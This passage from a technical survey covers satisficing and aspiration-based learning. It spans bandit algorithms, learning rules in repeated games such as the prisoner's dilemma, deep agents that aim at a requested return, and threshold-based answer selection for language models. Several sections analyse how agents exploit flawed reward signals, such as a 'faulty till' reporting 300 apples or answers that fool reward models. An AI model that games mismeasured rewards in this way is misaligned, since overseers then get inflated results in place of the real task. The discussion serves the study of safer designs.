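| Only the best policy is above it | Constant | Constant |
| Worse policies also reach it | Constant | May grow in proportion to T |
| No policy reaches it | Grows in proportion to T | As for UCRL2 |

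If the bar equals the best policy's average exactly, there is no constant guarantee. The second row shows the drawback of stopping early, which no better algorithm can remove. To ensure that ordinary regret grows more slowly than T on every problem, the agent has to keep testing policies that look inferior, in case it has misjudged them. Some of those policies are below the bar, so testing them adds satisficing regret. In the supplier example, the service can't both stop checking the third supplier and be sure of eventually settling on the first.

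Other researchers have extended the information account to tasks with many episodes. As Hajiabolhassan and Ortner describe this work, the agent learns a simplified model that is good enough to find a satisfactory policy. What counts as satisfactory depends on the information the agent has so far, not on a fixed threshold.

### A saving in exploration, not a limit on ambition

In this work, the agent uses the bar to decide when it may stop searching, and nothing makes it avoid options above the bar. Suppose a fourth supplier's bags go through a faulty scanner that records a score of 300 for each. Simple-Sat tries every supplier once, then buys only from the fourth, and its satisficing regret is very low. SAT-RL would make the same mistake, because it always follows the best policy in its model and uses the bar only to decide whether to explore further. When the bar is out of reach, Sat-UCB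 and SELECT both become ordinary maximizers, as Dumas's agents did, so their guarantee for an unreachable bar is a drawback for someone who wants to avoid extremes.

A designer could easily change this, because Sat-UCB's constant bound on satisficing regret holds whichever arm the agent pulls among those whose average is at or above the bar. The agent could choose the arm closest to the bar or apply a secondary criterion. If it chose the supplier closest to the bar, the service would settle on an average of 0.65 and leave the faulty scanner alone after the first bag.

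Even the first pull of an arm can do harm. Sat-UCB pulls every arm once before it starts choosing, and later it may pull any arm that could still turn out to be satisfactory. Michel and colleagues note that in the worst case the agent still has to explore all arms, though only for a limited number of pulls. Where a single pull could be disastrous, the designer has to exclude the dangerous arms before learning starts. Michel and colleagues also mention conservative bandits, in which the agent begins with a known acceptable arm and tries others only as long as its results stay close to that level. These agents still look for the best arm, but they suit a cautious designer better because they limit losses during the search.

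All the constant bounds also assume that the bar is set correctly. If the service sets it at 0.35, the third supplier is good enough, and the agent may stay with it forever without satisficing regret. Michel and colleagues suggest letting the agent raise its bar towards the best average it finds, but they expect this would lose the constant guarantee.

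## Adjusting the target from experience and against other learners

Bandit learners with a fixed target need someone to choose it, and they may settle for a poor option if it is too low or search forever if it is too high. An agent can instead adjust its own target, called its aspiration, raising it after high payoffs and lowering it after low ones. Researchers have studied such rules mostly in games, where an action's payoff depends on what other learners do. Whether two agents end up cooperating in these games can depend on their aspirations.

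### Repeat what works, change what doesn't

Under the simplest rule, win-stay, lose-shift, an agent repeats its last action if the payoff was at least its aspiration, and otherwise switches. The agent needs to know only its own action and payoff. This is useful because it is hard to infer another player's strategy even from the whole history of play, as Chen, Zhou and Wang note in *Cooperation among unequal players with aspiration-driven learning*.

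The standard test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets three apples if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, it gets four and the other gets none. The table shows what happens next when both agents follow win-stay, lose-shift with the same fixed aspiration.

| Aspiration | After both cooperate | After one defects | After both defect |
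|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both defect |
| 2 | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| 3.5 | Both defect | Both defect | Both cooperate |

Suppose both agents have an aspiration of 2, and one defects while the other cooperates. The defector gets four apples and the cooperator gets none, so the cooperator switches to defection. Both then get one apple, which is below their aspiration, so both switch to cooperation. Mutual cooperation meets their aspiration, so they continue cooperating. With an aspiration of 0.5, one apple is enough, so mutual defection lasts. With an aspiration of 3.5, even mutual cooperation falls short, so the pair alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, averaging two apples each.

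An aspiration of two apples doesn't protect an agent from an opponent that always defects. The agent gets one apple when it defects and none when it cooperates. Both are below its aspiration, so it switches every round and averages half an apple. The opponent averages 2.5 apples, less than the three it would get from mutual cooperation. But if defecting against a cooperator gave the opponent six apples, it would average 3.5 and would do better by always defecting.

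### Changing probabilities instead of actions

The learning model that Bush and Mosteller proposed in 1955 replaces the sudden switch with a gradual one. The agent chooses each action with some probability and, after each round, calculates a stimulus

s = (payoff − A) / m

where A is the aspiration and m is the largest possible distance between a payoff and A. It then updates the probability p of the action it has just taken:

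p ← p + ℓ · s · (1 − p) if s ≥ 0

p ← p + ℓ · s · p if s < 0

The learning rate ℓ is between 0 and 1. If ℓ is 1 and every stimulus counts as either 1 or −1, the learning rule is win-stay, lose-shift.

Suppose A = 2 and ℓ = ½, and both agents start by cooperating half the time. After mutual cooperation the stimulus is ½, and each agent's probability of cooperating rises to 62.5 per cent. Mutual defection raises it by the same amount, by making defecting less likely. If only one agent defects, the probability falls to 25 per cent for both, because one was rewarded for defecting and the other was punished for cooperating. On average these changes cancel when both cooperate about 37 per cent of the time.

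The pair can leave this state only through a run of mutual cooperation, in which each round makes the next more likely. When each agent cooperates with a probability of 37 per cent, the chance that such a run starts at once and never ends is about 0.15 per cent. In a long game there are many opportunities for a run to start, so the agents eventually lock into cooperation. Flache and Macy (2002) call this stochastic collusion. They show that the Bush–Mosteller and Roth–Erev models are special cases of a more general model, and that both predict stochastic collusion.

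With a learning rate of ℓ = 0.1, the changes still cancel at 37 per cent cooperation, but the chance of an endless run from there is below one in a trillion. In practice, agents that learn in small steps would stay at that low rate of cooperation.

### Letting the aspiration follow the payoffs

An agent can move its aspiration a fixed share ε of the way towards each payoff:

A ← A + ε · (payoff − A)

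Now small steps help cooperation. Suppose two agents play win-stay, lose-shift and have cooperated until both aspirations are 3, and then one defects by mistake. With ε = 0.1, the defector's aspiration rises to 3.1 and the other's falls to 2.7. In the next round both defect and get one apple, which disappoints both, so they go back to cooperating. With ε = 0.9, the exploited agent's aspiration falls to 0.3, so one apple satisfies it and it keeps defecting, while the original defector goes back to cooperating. From then on they take turns exploiting each other and average 1.5 apples each per round. In this example, the pair recovers only if ε is below ⅔, which keeps the exploited agent's aspiration above 1.

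In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) studied a version in which a disappointed agent switches with a probability that depends on the size of the disappointment. Each aspiration also occasionally moves by a small random amount, called a tremble. If aspirations adapt slowly enough and trembles are rare enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run.

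The trembles are necessary because without them play always settles on one combination of actions, and any combination can become permanent, as *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011) proves. For example, an agent that gets nothing while the other gets four may come to accept nothing before it switches actions. The paper also corrects the 1998 proof, which relied on a continuity property that the random process lacks. The new argument works for any number of players and actions, but the paper's results on which outcome wins don't extend beyond coordination games to the prisoner's dilemma.

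Other ways of forming aspirations lead to weaker conclusions. Ray, Bendor and Mookherjee (2001) review a range of these models. In some, the aspiration is fixed but must equal the long-run average payoff, as in *Aspirations, adaptive learning and cooperation in repeated games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994). In others, it follows the agent's own past payoffs or those of its peers.

In Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001), *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, two players keep their aspirations fixed during a long round, then adjust them towards the average payoff. A pair of actions can last only if each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself. The pair must also be either Pareto-efficient (no change could help one player without hurting the other) or a protected Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own action alone, and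 "protected" means roughly that such a change wouldn't hurt the other player either.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both pass this test. Mutual defection passes because an agent that switches to cooperating only helps the other. The outcome where only one agent cooperates fails, because the cooperator gets nothing and could guarantee itself one apple by defecting. Which of the two mutual outcomes lasts depends on the initial aspirations, so a designer who relies on this rule must choose them carefully.

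### Finding the best outcome together

In a coordination game, some outcomes are at least as good for every player as all the others, but the players may settle on a worse one. Chasparis and colleagues use the stag hunt as an example. Each player gets 4 if both choose A and 3 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the player who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 2. Both (A, A) and (B, B) are Nash equilibria.

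Their agents update aspirations with a step size ε, and in each round an aspiration may tremble, or shift at random, with probability λ. The more disappointed an agent is, the more likely it is to switch actions. Suppose both agents choose B and are used to a payoff of 3, and a tremble raises one agent's aspiration slightly above 3. That agent eventually tries A and gets 0, while the other agent's payoff drops to 2. Both are now disappointed and may end up both choosing A, which satisfies them.

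Moving back from A to B is much harder. If a tremble disrupts (A, A), both learners' aspirations start near 4 and fall by at most 4ε per round. With ε = 0.001, they stay above 3 for about 250 rounds. Until they drop to 3, (B, B) still falls short of them, so the learners keep searching and will almost certainly return to (A, A) first.

Chasparis and colleagues prove that, as trembles become rare and ε then becomes small, the share of time players spend outside the best outcomes approaches zero. The proof assumes small trembles, a game in which leaving the best outcomes always lowers every player's payoff, and one of two further conditions.

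- Every player gets its highest possible payoff in each of the best outcomes.
- The players' payoffs in any one outcome differ by less than the smallest loss from leaving the best outcomes.

The stag hunt meets the first condition, and there the proof covers trembles of up to 1/16 of a point.

In a simulation, six computers in a ring each chose which neighbours to link to. Each gained a point for every other computer that could reach it and lost ⅛ of a point for each link it made. In the best network, each computer makes one link and scores 4.875 points. The computers chose this network with a frequency approaching one, although the game falls outside the proof because some departures from the best network do not lower some computers' scores.

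The settings also fell outside the theory, because the proof assumes that aspirations settle long before the next tremble. Both ε and λ were about 0.001, so an aspiration took about 1,000 rounds to adapt, while one or another of the six agents trembled about every 170 rounds. The rule may therefore work under conditions the theorem doesn't cover, but Chasparis and colleagues show only one typical run.

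They also studied a game in which several users share a radio channel and only the one transmitting with the most power gets through. If the game meets the second condition, each of n users succeeds 1/n of the time in the long run. In a simulation with two users, each succeeded about half the time, and collisions almost disappeared. But the users change places only after a tremble, so one of them can keep the channel for a long time.

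In all these games the aspiration ends up at the highest payoff the players can reach together, so the rule doesn't suit a designer who wants to avoid the maximum.

### When aspirations go wrong

A lucky payoff can make an agent leave a good option. Suppose an agent usually gets four apples from one stall, and the only other stall gives two. One day the first stall gives eight extra apples. With ε = 0.2, the aspiration rises from 4 to 5.6, so the usual four apples are no longer enough. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the agent then alternates between the stalls and spends two of the next four days at the worse one before four apples satisfy it again. With ε = 0.02, the aspiration rises only to 4.16 but falls back so slowly that the agent spends four days at the worse stall.

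If the agent instead switches with a probability proportional to its disappointment, the step size ε hardly matters. After a windfall of size L, the disappointments from staying at the same stall are εL, εL(1 − ε), εL(1 − ε)² and so on, which add up to L for any ε. A smaller step only spreads them over more days. Ignoring small shortfalls works better. If the agent ignores those below half an apple, a windfall of eight apples has no effect with ε = 0.02 but still makes it leave with ε = 0.2.

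Another remedy is to judge an action by its average payoff over many rounds. According to Chasparis and colleagues, Arieli and Babichenko let players commit to a series of actions for k rounds at a time and use the average payoff from all earlier blocks as the aspiration. With two players, the payoffs come close to a Pareto-efficient outcome if k is large enough.

The same effect is more dangerous when the reward is flawed. If an agent with an aspiration of 4 once uses the faulty till and gets a receipt for 300 apples, a step size of 0.1 raises its aspiration to 33.6. Every correctly recorded purchase then falls short of that aspiration, so the agent keeps trying other actions until it finds the faulty till again or its aspiration falls far enough.

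The opposite problem is that an agent gets used to whatever it receives. After a permanent fall of size G in its payoff, its disappointments add up to G/ε. An agent with a large ε therefore soon stops objecting, and a patient opponent can take advantage of this. In the ultimatum minigame, one player offers an even or an uneven split, and the other can reject the uneven one, in which case both get nothing. Suppose the first player has always offered five of ten apples and starts offering only two. If the second player rejects each offer with a probability of one tenth of its disappointment, its chance of never rejecting one is 51 per cent with ε = 0.5 and about 0.1 per cent with ε = 0.05.

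Numerical results by Napel (2002) fit this. When two aspiration learners played the minigame repeatedly, stubborn players did better, meaning those who adapted their aspirations slowly and were slow to change their action even after a large disappointment. According to the abstract of *Aspiration adaptation in the ultimatum minigame*, large and frequent trembles are also an advantage. So the small, rare trembles that the convergence proofs require may put an agent at a disadvantage against an opponent that trembles more strongly or more often. In the limit the players reach an efficient outcome, but the learning rule doesn't favour any particular division of the apples.

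In *Satisficing Q-Learning*, Goodrich and Quigley add small random amounts to the estimated penalties of actions, so that one bad result doesn't make the agent give up an action for good. Their learning rate shrinks over time, so constant noise would eventually outweigh the agent's experience. To prevent this, they multiply the size of the noise by 0.999 after each trial.

A more basic limit is that an agent's own payoffs may not show what is possible. An agent that has met only defection has received only zeros and ones, so it can't tell from its payoffs that it could get three. Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1998), in *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels*, studied when adaptive aspirations lead to efficient outcomes in games with two players and two actions. Their results suggest that rules that use only one's own payoff are not enough in many kinds of social interaction.

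Using other players' payoffs to set a learner's target, or aspiration, can help. In Posch's *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation*, members of a large population play single rounds against random opponents. If each player takes its current opponent's last payoff as its aspiration, the population gets the highest payoff that all its members can share equally. In *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, a large population shares one aspiration that follows a statistic such as the average payoff. If the players respond strongly enough to payoffs below this aspiration, a constant fraction of them keeps cooperating.

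The aspiration level also matters in these larger groups. In *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, players on a grid copy a neighbour only when their own payoff is below a fixed aspiration. Intermediate aspirations can make cooperation almost universal, but high aspirations remove the benefit because nearly everyone is dissatisfied and keeps copying. In *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2021) let the aspiration follow the player's payoff and found that the outcome depends on its starting value, which the designer still has to choose.

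### Satisficing paths

Recent work on multi-agent reinforcement learning keeps the idea that satisfied players don't change their strategies, but defines satisfaction differently. A player is satisfied if its strategy is a best response, meaning that no other strategy would earn it more against the other players' current strategies. A satisficing path is a sequence of strategies in which satisfied players never change and dissatisfied players may switch to any strategy, including a worse one.

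This definition can reverse the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with an aspiration of two apples is satisfied with mutual cooperation. On a satisficing path, neither player is satisfied with it, because each could get four apples by defecting, and the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Players on such a path are maximizers that experiment while they are dissatisfied.

The paths are useful because players that always switch to a best response can cycle forever. Suppose a newcomer wants to sell apples at the same end of the market as an established seller, who wants them to be at opposite ends. If both start on the left, the established seller moves right, the newcomer follows, the established seller moves back left, and the cycle repeats. The only equilibrium is for each to choose an end at random with equal probability.

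A satisficing path gets there in two steps. At the start only the established seller is dissatisfied. It changes to going right with probability 0.8, but it is still dissatisfied because going right every time would be better. The newcomer is now dissatisfied too, because it would do better on the right. Both are therefore free to switch to choosing at random.

*Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a path exists from any starting point in every game with finitely many players and actions, when the players choose once and at the same time. With n players, the path takes at most n steps. In the proof, as in the example, the dissatisfied players choose strategies at each step that keep them dissatisfied and make at least one more player dissatisfied. If everyone ends up dissatisfied, all can move to an equilibrium at once. If no other player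 can be made dissatisfied, the dissatisfied players can reach an equilibrium among themselves that leaves the others satisfied.

The theorem shows only that a path exists. The proof constructs this path using full knowledge of the game, whereas a learner usually doesn't know the other players' payoffs, and the final jump can require an impractical amount of computation. In practice, dissatisfied players would have to search at random, which can take very long. Yongacoglu and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that algorithms could improve rewards in the usual way and switch to random or deliberately worse strategies only when play starts to cycle.

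The result also doesn't yet cover most reinforcement learning tasks. In a Markov game, the players' actions affect the next state as well as the rewards. *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) proves that satisficing paths to equilibrium exist in symmetric Markov games with any number of players. In the proof, dissatisfied players copy another player's policy until the group is in equilibrium or everyone is dissatisfied and can change policy freely. It is still an open question whether such paths always exist in asymmetric Markov games with three or more players.

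Learners also need some tolerance, because they can only estimate whether they are playing a best response. A player with a tolerance of 0.1 keeps its strategy if no other would earn more than 0.1 extra. More outcomes then count as equilibria, but the players have less freedom to move towards them. The 2021 proof for symmetric games allows any tolerance. For games in general, Yongacoglu and colleagues don't know whether their theorem holds with even a small tolerance, because their proof relies on players being exactly indifferent between strategies.

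## Moving from small test worlds to deep networks

The planners that guarantee a target return on average work on tasks small enough to list state by state, such as the trip to the market. An agent that sees through a camera or plays a video game rarely meets the same image twice, so it needs a neural network that generalizes from what it has seen. Several groups have trained deep agents using a requested return or a level of return that counts as good enough. Nearly all of these agents still maximize some quantity, though often not the return.

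### What keeps the exact planners small

The planner of Dima and colleagues needs values for every state the agent could reach. If a household keeps between zero and nine pieces of each of twenty foods, there are 10²⁰ possible stocks, and a computer that handled a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years for one backward pass. Adding the time step to the state, the usual way to rule out repeated states, multiplies the number of states by the number of time steps, which is 54,000 for an agent that acts 15 times a second for an hour.

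To cover the full range of requests for one metric, the builder also has to find the policies that maximize and minimize it, which means solving two ordinary reinforcement learning problems before the agent can aim at anything in between. With logged data, the minimizing policy may be harder to find, because people rarely record a task being done as badly as possible. Less extreme reference policies avoid this problem but narrow the range of requests the agent can meet.

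The linear programs need not rule out large action sets. With one metric, the agent needs only a formula, because it mixes a freely chosen action with one that moves the total the other way. With eight metrics and twenty actions, it solves 180 small programs to find which actions lie in which direction, and about twenty more to place the targets. A robot arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint has ten million actions, which would take 90 million programs per step. But the proof needs only one suitable action in each direction, and the action chosen by the reference policy for that direction always qualifies. So the agent could keep its guarantee by checking only the nine reference actions and a random sample of the others.

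### Learning the corners instead of calculating them

Dima and colleagues suggest learning the reference policies' totals with expected SARSA, which also has a neural network version. For two metrics, the network would output six numbers per action, one for each metric under each of three policies. They also propose approximate dynamic programming, which runs the backward calculation on a sample of states and fits a function to the results. The only reported trials are preliminary experiments with one metric, which used the first approach.

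Learned corners make the agent miss its target in a way that is easy to calculate. If Vᵢ and Qᵢ are the estimated totals of reference policy i, the error in the Bellman equation for that policy is

bᵢ(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + Vᵢ(s′)] − Qᵢ(s, a)

With exact values, bᵢ is zero. Otherwise, if the target is a weighted average of the corners with weights wᵢ, the agent's expected total moves away from the target by Σᵢ wᵢ · bᵢ(s, a) at that step. An error of 0.01 apples in the same direction at each of 375 steps adds up to 3.75 apples.

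The builder should also calculate each state value from the action values instead of training a second network. If the two networks disagree, the reference policy's own action may no longer reach its corner, and the agent may find no candidate for that direction. Safety criteria that depend on future steps, such as the variance of the total, need another round of learning.

PIK describes SatisfIA, the project behind these ideas, as a team of about 15 part-time volunteers looking for funding. Heitzig's more recent work with Potham, on preserving people's power, has a similar computational problem, because its measure adds up a probability for every goal a person might pursue. If the goals are the household's possible stocks, there are again 10²⁰ of them.

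### Handing targets down a hierarchy

An agent can also avoid planning far ahead by splitting a long task into subtasks. Dima and colleagues mention that the upper level of a hierarchy could choose the subtasks and give each one to a lower level as a target region. Suppose an agent shops for a month, making 30 trips of 50 steps each. A single planner has to plan 1,500 steps ahead. With two levels, the upper planner makes 30 decisions, such as "bring home four to six apples today for at most three euros", and the lower planner never plans more than 50 steps ahead.

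The averages add up correctly across the levels as long as the lower level keeps its expected totals in the region it was given. But the upper level's plan also depends on the state in which each trip ends, and a target for the average doesn't determine that. An agent that brings home either no apples or ten with equal chance averages five, but half the time the fridge is empty and the next day's plan has to be different. The upper level would therefore need to learn a model of which states each request leads to while the lower level is still learning its own task.

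Dima and colleagues do not test a hierarchy. They also note that its top level could still maximize an objective, in which case the moderate targets at lower levels would only be steps in a maximizer's plan.

### A deep agent that takes a requested return

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, built a deep agent called DηN (pronounced "din") that aims at a return the user requests. They add a running balance c, called the stock, to the state:

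c′ = (c + r) / γ

Without discounting, the stock c is minus the number of apples still missing, so an agent that should collect three apples starts with a stock of −3. Planning for the threshold criterion uses the same number without the minus sign. The agent looks for the policy with the smallest expected distance |c + G|, where G is the return from the current step on.

DηN learns the distribution of the return because it can't calculate this distance from an average. Suppose the agent needs five more apples and can buy either a net of four or a raffle ticket that yields ten or nothing with equal chance. The ticket yields five apples on average but always misses the target by five, while the net misses by one. DηN represents the distribution by a list of quantiles (values that the return stays below with a given probability). To choose an action, it adds the stock to each quantile, averages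 the distances from zero, and takes the action with the smallest average. In training, it updates the list for an action towards the reward plus the discounted list for the best next action, as Q-learning does with single numbers.

Ávila Pires and colleagues also prove that a planning version of this method works. If the episode has a fixed length, the planner finds an optimal policy after as many passes as there are steps. If the task may go on forever and the agent discounts rewards, each further pass tightens the guarantee, even when states repeat. This removes the ban on loops, but only for some objectives, such as absolute distance. For squared distance, they prove the result only for episodes of limited length.

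The probability of exceeding a level doesn't qualify in endless tasks. If success is still certain after waiting one more step, the agent may wait forever, like the agent at the stall with a target of one apple.

DηN aims to come close to the requested return in every episode, even if this makes it miss the request on average. In the market with packs of three apples, an agent asked for 2.5 always walks and buys one pack. Any request between 1.5 and 4.5 gives three apples, so a plot of delivered against requested return looks like a staircase. This suits a household that wants three apples on most days, but one that needs 2.5 on average would end up with a surplus.

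Aiming for the target in each episode has two advantages. First, in the earlier choice between a sure 5 and a gamble for 10 or −10, a return-conditioned network given a target of 10 always gambles. An agent that minimizes the expected distance to the target takes the sure 5, because it misses by 5 while the gamble misses by 10 on average. Second, an agent asked for five apples has no reason to use the faulty till, because a receipt for 300 misses by 295. An agent that only has to average five might still use it on rare occasions.

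DηN is still a maximizer by SatisfIA's definition, because it maximizes closeness to the request. Like Dumas's agents, it also maximizes the return itself when the request is higher than any possible return.

### What the gridworld and Pong tests found

In the first test, DηN moved around a 4 × 4 grid, where one corner gave a reward of 2 and another gave −1. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained it 30 times and ran each trained agent for 200 episodes per requested return. When asked for 7, the agents obtained 6.95 on average. They obtained 3.00 when asked for 3 and −7.87 when asked for −8. The average distance between the requested and obtained returns was at most 0.15 for all eight requests. When asked for a return it had just produced, each agent missed by less than 0.031 every time, so most of the error probably came from requests that no path could meet exactly.

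A second test had no cell with a negative reward and used a discount factor of ½. The agent achieved target returns such as 1, 0.5 and 0.25 almost exactly by waiting until discounting had shrunk the reward to the target. This is the correct solution to the task as stated, but it would not satisfy a user who wanted a smaller reward rather than the same reward later.

DηN did less well in a test with two measured quantities, where the agent had to collect at least a given amount and finish as quickly as possible. The objective had a penalty of 1 for each step and 50 for each unit of shortfall. When the target was at least 1, an optimal agent would need at most eight steps, but DηN took 11.6 steps and collected 1.4 on average. When Ávila Pires and colleagues raised the shortfall penalty to 500, which should hardly affect an optimal agent, DηN collected 3.4. They suspect that the larger penalty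 magnifies small errors in the estimated returns and makes the agent too cautious. A severe penalty for falling short can therefore cause an agent to overshoot its target.

The hardest test was the Atari game Pong, in which each player tries to get a ball past the other. To reach a low requested score, the agent has to let its opponent win points. The table shows averages over 12 training runs.

| Requested score (discounted) | Delivered score | Average distance |
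|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

Across these seven requests, DηN misses by 0.42 on average, while an agent that always scored 0 would miss by 2. One trained network met six of the seven requests closely. Most return-conditioned networks showed much weaker control on robot logs, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

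Two features of the test limit what it proves. First, Ávila Pires and colleagues cut the games from thirty minutes to 25 seconds. With their discount factor of 0.997 and 15 actions a second, a point scored after 25 seconds counts as only 0.32 points, and one scored after a minute as 0.07, so the agent could barely influence its discounted score later in a game. Second, the agent failed when asked for a discounted score of 4. Ávila Pires and colleagues believe the training data contained too few episodes with such scores. A score of 4 may also be impossible to earn in 25 seconds. Training an ordinary maximizer on the same short games would test this.

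The Pong results depended on a trick called stock editing. When the agent wins a point in a recorded rally, its stock might rise from −3, but the ball would have moved the same way with any other stock. Before each training update, the recorded stocks are replaced with new ones that start from a random value between −9 and 9, so one episode teaches the agent about many requests. Attempts to reproduce the results without stock editing failed.

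DηN learns a separate distribution for each measured quantity. That is enough if the objective adds up the distances for apples and euros, but then the builder must decide how many euros of deviation are as bad as one apple. A target region avoids this choice. An objective such as the straight-line distance from a target point requires the joint distribution, which DηN doesn't learn.

### One network for many games

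Return-conditioned networks have grown much larger than this. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained a single transformer with 200 million parameters on recordings of 41 Atari games. The recordings contain 4.1 billion steps played by learning agents at all stages from beginner to expert. The network reached 126 per cent of human performance, compared with 101 per cent for the recordings, averaged over the middle half of the games' scores. Agents each trained on a single game still did best.

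Larger versions of the network scored higher, whereas conservative Q-learning did not improve with larger networks. Training on all the recorded episodes worked better than training on only the best tenth. This suggests that the poor and middling episodes that a request for a moderate return depends on don't have to lower a large network's performance.

The user doesn't enter a return here. The network first predicts how likely each possible return R is from the current situation, and then draws a return from a distribution tilted towards high values:

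P̃(R) ∝ P(R | history) · exp[κ · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)]

Lee and colleagues set κ to 10 and let returns range from −20 to 100, so the tilt favors a return of 100 over a return of 40 by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Even if the network assigns 100 a probability a hundred times lower than 40, the agent still aims for 100 more often. The agent doesn't strictly maximize, because it draws returns and actions at random, but the tilt pushes it towards the highest return that the network predicts is plausible. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) continues this work on choosing which return to command.

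A builder could replace the exponential tilt with one that peaks at a moderate return, which Lee and colleagues didn't try. The agent could also refuse a requested return when the network assigns it almost no probability in the current situation, a check that return-conditioned networks lack. But the prediction describes what the recorded players would have achieved, so the agent would refuse some returns that it could reach by playing better.

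The 126 per cent result shows that conditioning on returns works at this scale, but it does not measure how accurately the agent delivers a requested return. Lee and colleagues also trained the final network only once because of the cost, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The network receives each reward only as −1, 0 or 1, so an event worth ten points counts the same as one worth 200. A command of 30 therefore asks for 30 more positive rewards than negative ones, not for 30 points. A household could not use such a network to order a set number of apples, because a bag of two and a crate of six would both count as 1.

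### Deep agents that explore less

The bandit rules that stop exploring once they find a good-enough option are also hard to combine with neural networks. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's rule, for instance, depends on how often the agent has tried each option, and such counts are useless if every camera image is new. *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (2021) says this rule is difficult to use in deep reinforcement learning because it lacks a way to learn from features.

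*Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) extends the information-theoretic approach behind BLASTS to deep networks. The network represents uncertainty about the best action values, so the agent can draw several plausible sets of values from it. Thompson sampling would act on a single draw, but this agent looks for an action that is close to the best across many draws and that it can identify with little further information. The loss from an action is the squared difference between its value and the best action's value, and the designer chooses the weight β on this loss.

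Suppose the agent thinks three stalls are equally likely to be worth 5, 0 and 4 apples or 0, 5 and 4 apples. The third stall has a squared loss of 1 in both cases, but choosing it requires no information. Finding out which of the other two is better takes one bit, or 0.69 in the natural units the formula uses. The agent therefore goes to the third stall if β is below 0.69, and explores the other two if β is higher.

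This example also shows why β is hard to set. If each apple counts as ten points, the squared losses become 100 times larger, and the switch happens at β = 0.0069. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that a builder has to tune β for every problem. The method also needs more computation per step than Thompson sampling.

Arumugam and colleagues tested the method on small grids, with 100,000 frames of training, and on a task with three rivers. The agent had to swim upstream for a reward, which was smaller in rivers with weaker currents. Depending on β, it settled for an easier river or learned to swim up the hardest one. With one value of β, it learned the best behaviour faster than Thompson sampling, which corresponds to a β of about a million. These results show that the idea works in a neural network, but the team left a large-scale test to future work.

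The agent still maximizes value minus a penalty for learning, and the squared loss makes it especially likely to pursue exploits. Suppose the agent thinks the faulty till is equally likely to yield 300 apples or none, while an honest purchase yields six. If the till yields 300, the honest purchase has a squared loss of about 86,000, so the agent will always try the till, even with a β of 0.001.

### Acceptable demonstrations and acceptable answers

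In imitation learning, an agent learns a task from people's demonstrations, and many methods assume that the people were trying to do it nearly perfectly. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, assume instead that each person stopped at an outcome they found acceptable. Their method trains a deep policy to exceed a demonstrator's acceptable level, including on demonstrations it hasn't seen, without estimating that level. It uses a margin-based objective, which in general keeps penalizing a policy until it beats the comparison by some amount.

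*Value-Aligned Imitation via focused Satisficing*, which describes the same approach, gives the example of landing a spacecraft in a simulator. A slow, jerky landing may satisfy a novice as long as the craft doesn't crash. If the machine is much more capable than the people it learns from, it may satisfy people with different priorities at the same time. If it lands both faster and more smoothly than any of them did, nobody has to decide how many extra seconds a smoother landing is worth.

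Shah and colleagues report that their policies guarantee acceptable behaviour much more often than those of existing imitation methods, and earn competitive returns. However, the satisficers here are the people, while the agent maximizes the chance that they are satisfied, and nothing stops it from going far beyond their level. That is harmless in the landing example, but an agent that imitates people's shopping and tries to surpass all of them would buy too many apples.

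*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) similarly combines thresholds with a maximized quantity in language models. Its method, SITAlign, changes how a trained model produces answers without retraining it. Reward models, which are networks trained to score answers, rate each answer on several criteria. SITAlign maximizes one of these scores while keeping the others above set thresholds. Suppose three answers have helpfulness scores of 9, 8 and 5 and harmlessness scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.95. With a harmlessness threshold of 0.6, SITAlign picks the second answer, the more helpful of the two that pass.

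SITAlign therefore satisfices only on the secondary rewards. If the helpfulness model wrongly gives an answer a score of 30 and the answer just passes the harmlessness threshold, the method will choose it. The thresholds protect the user only against harms that the secondary reward models can detect.

A language model could also satisfice in Simon's original sense, by generating answers one at a time and stopping at the first that passes every threshold. This amounts to conditioning on success, as *From Outcomes to Actions* does when it trains language-model agents. If a fifth of the model's answers pass, it needs five attempts on average. An answer that fools the reward models can become at most five times as likely as before, because the procedure discards answers without ranking them. A maximizer that compares many answers will almost certainly find the one that fools its reward model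 best. The bound weakens as the thresholds rise. If only one answer in a thousand passes, an answer that fools the reward models can become a thousand times as likely.
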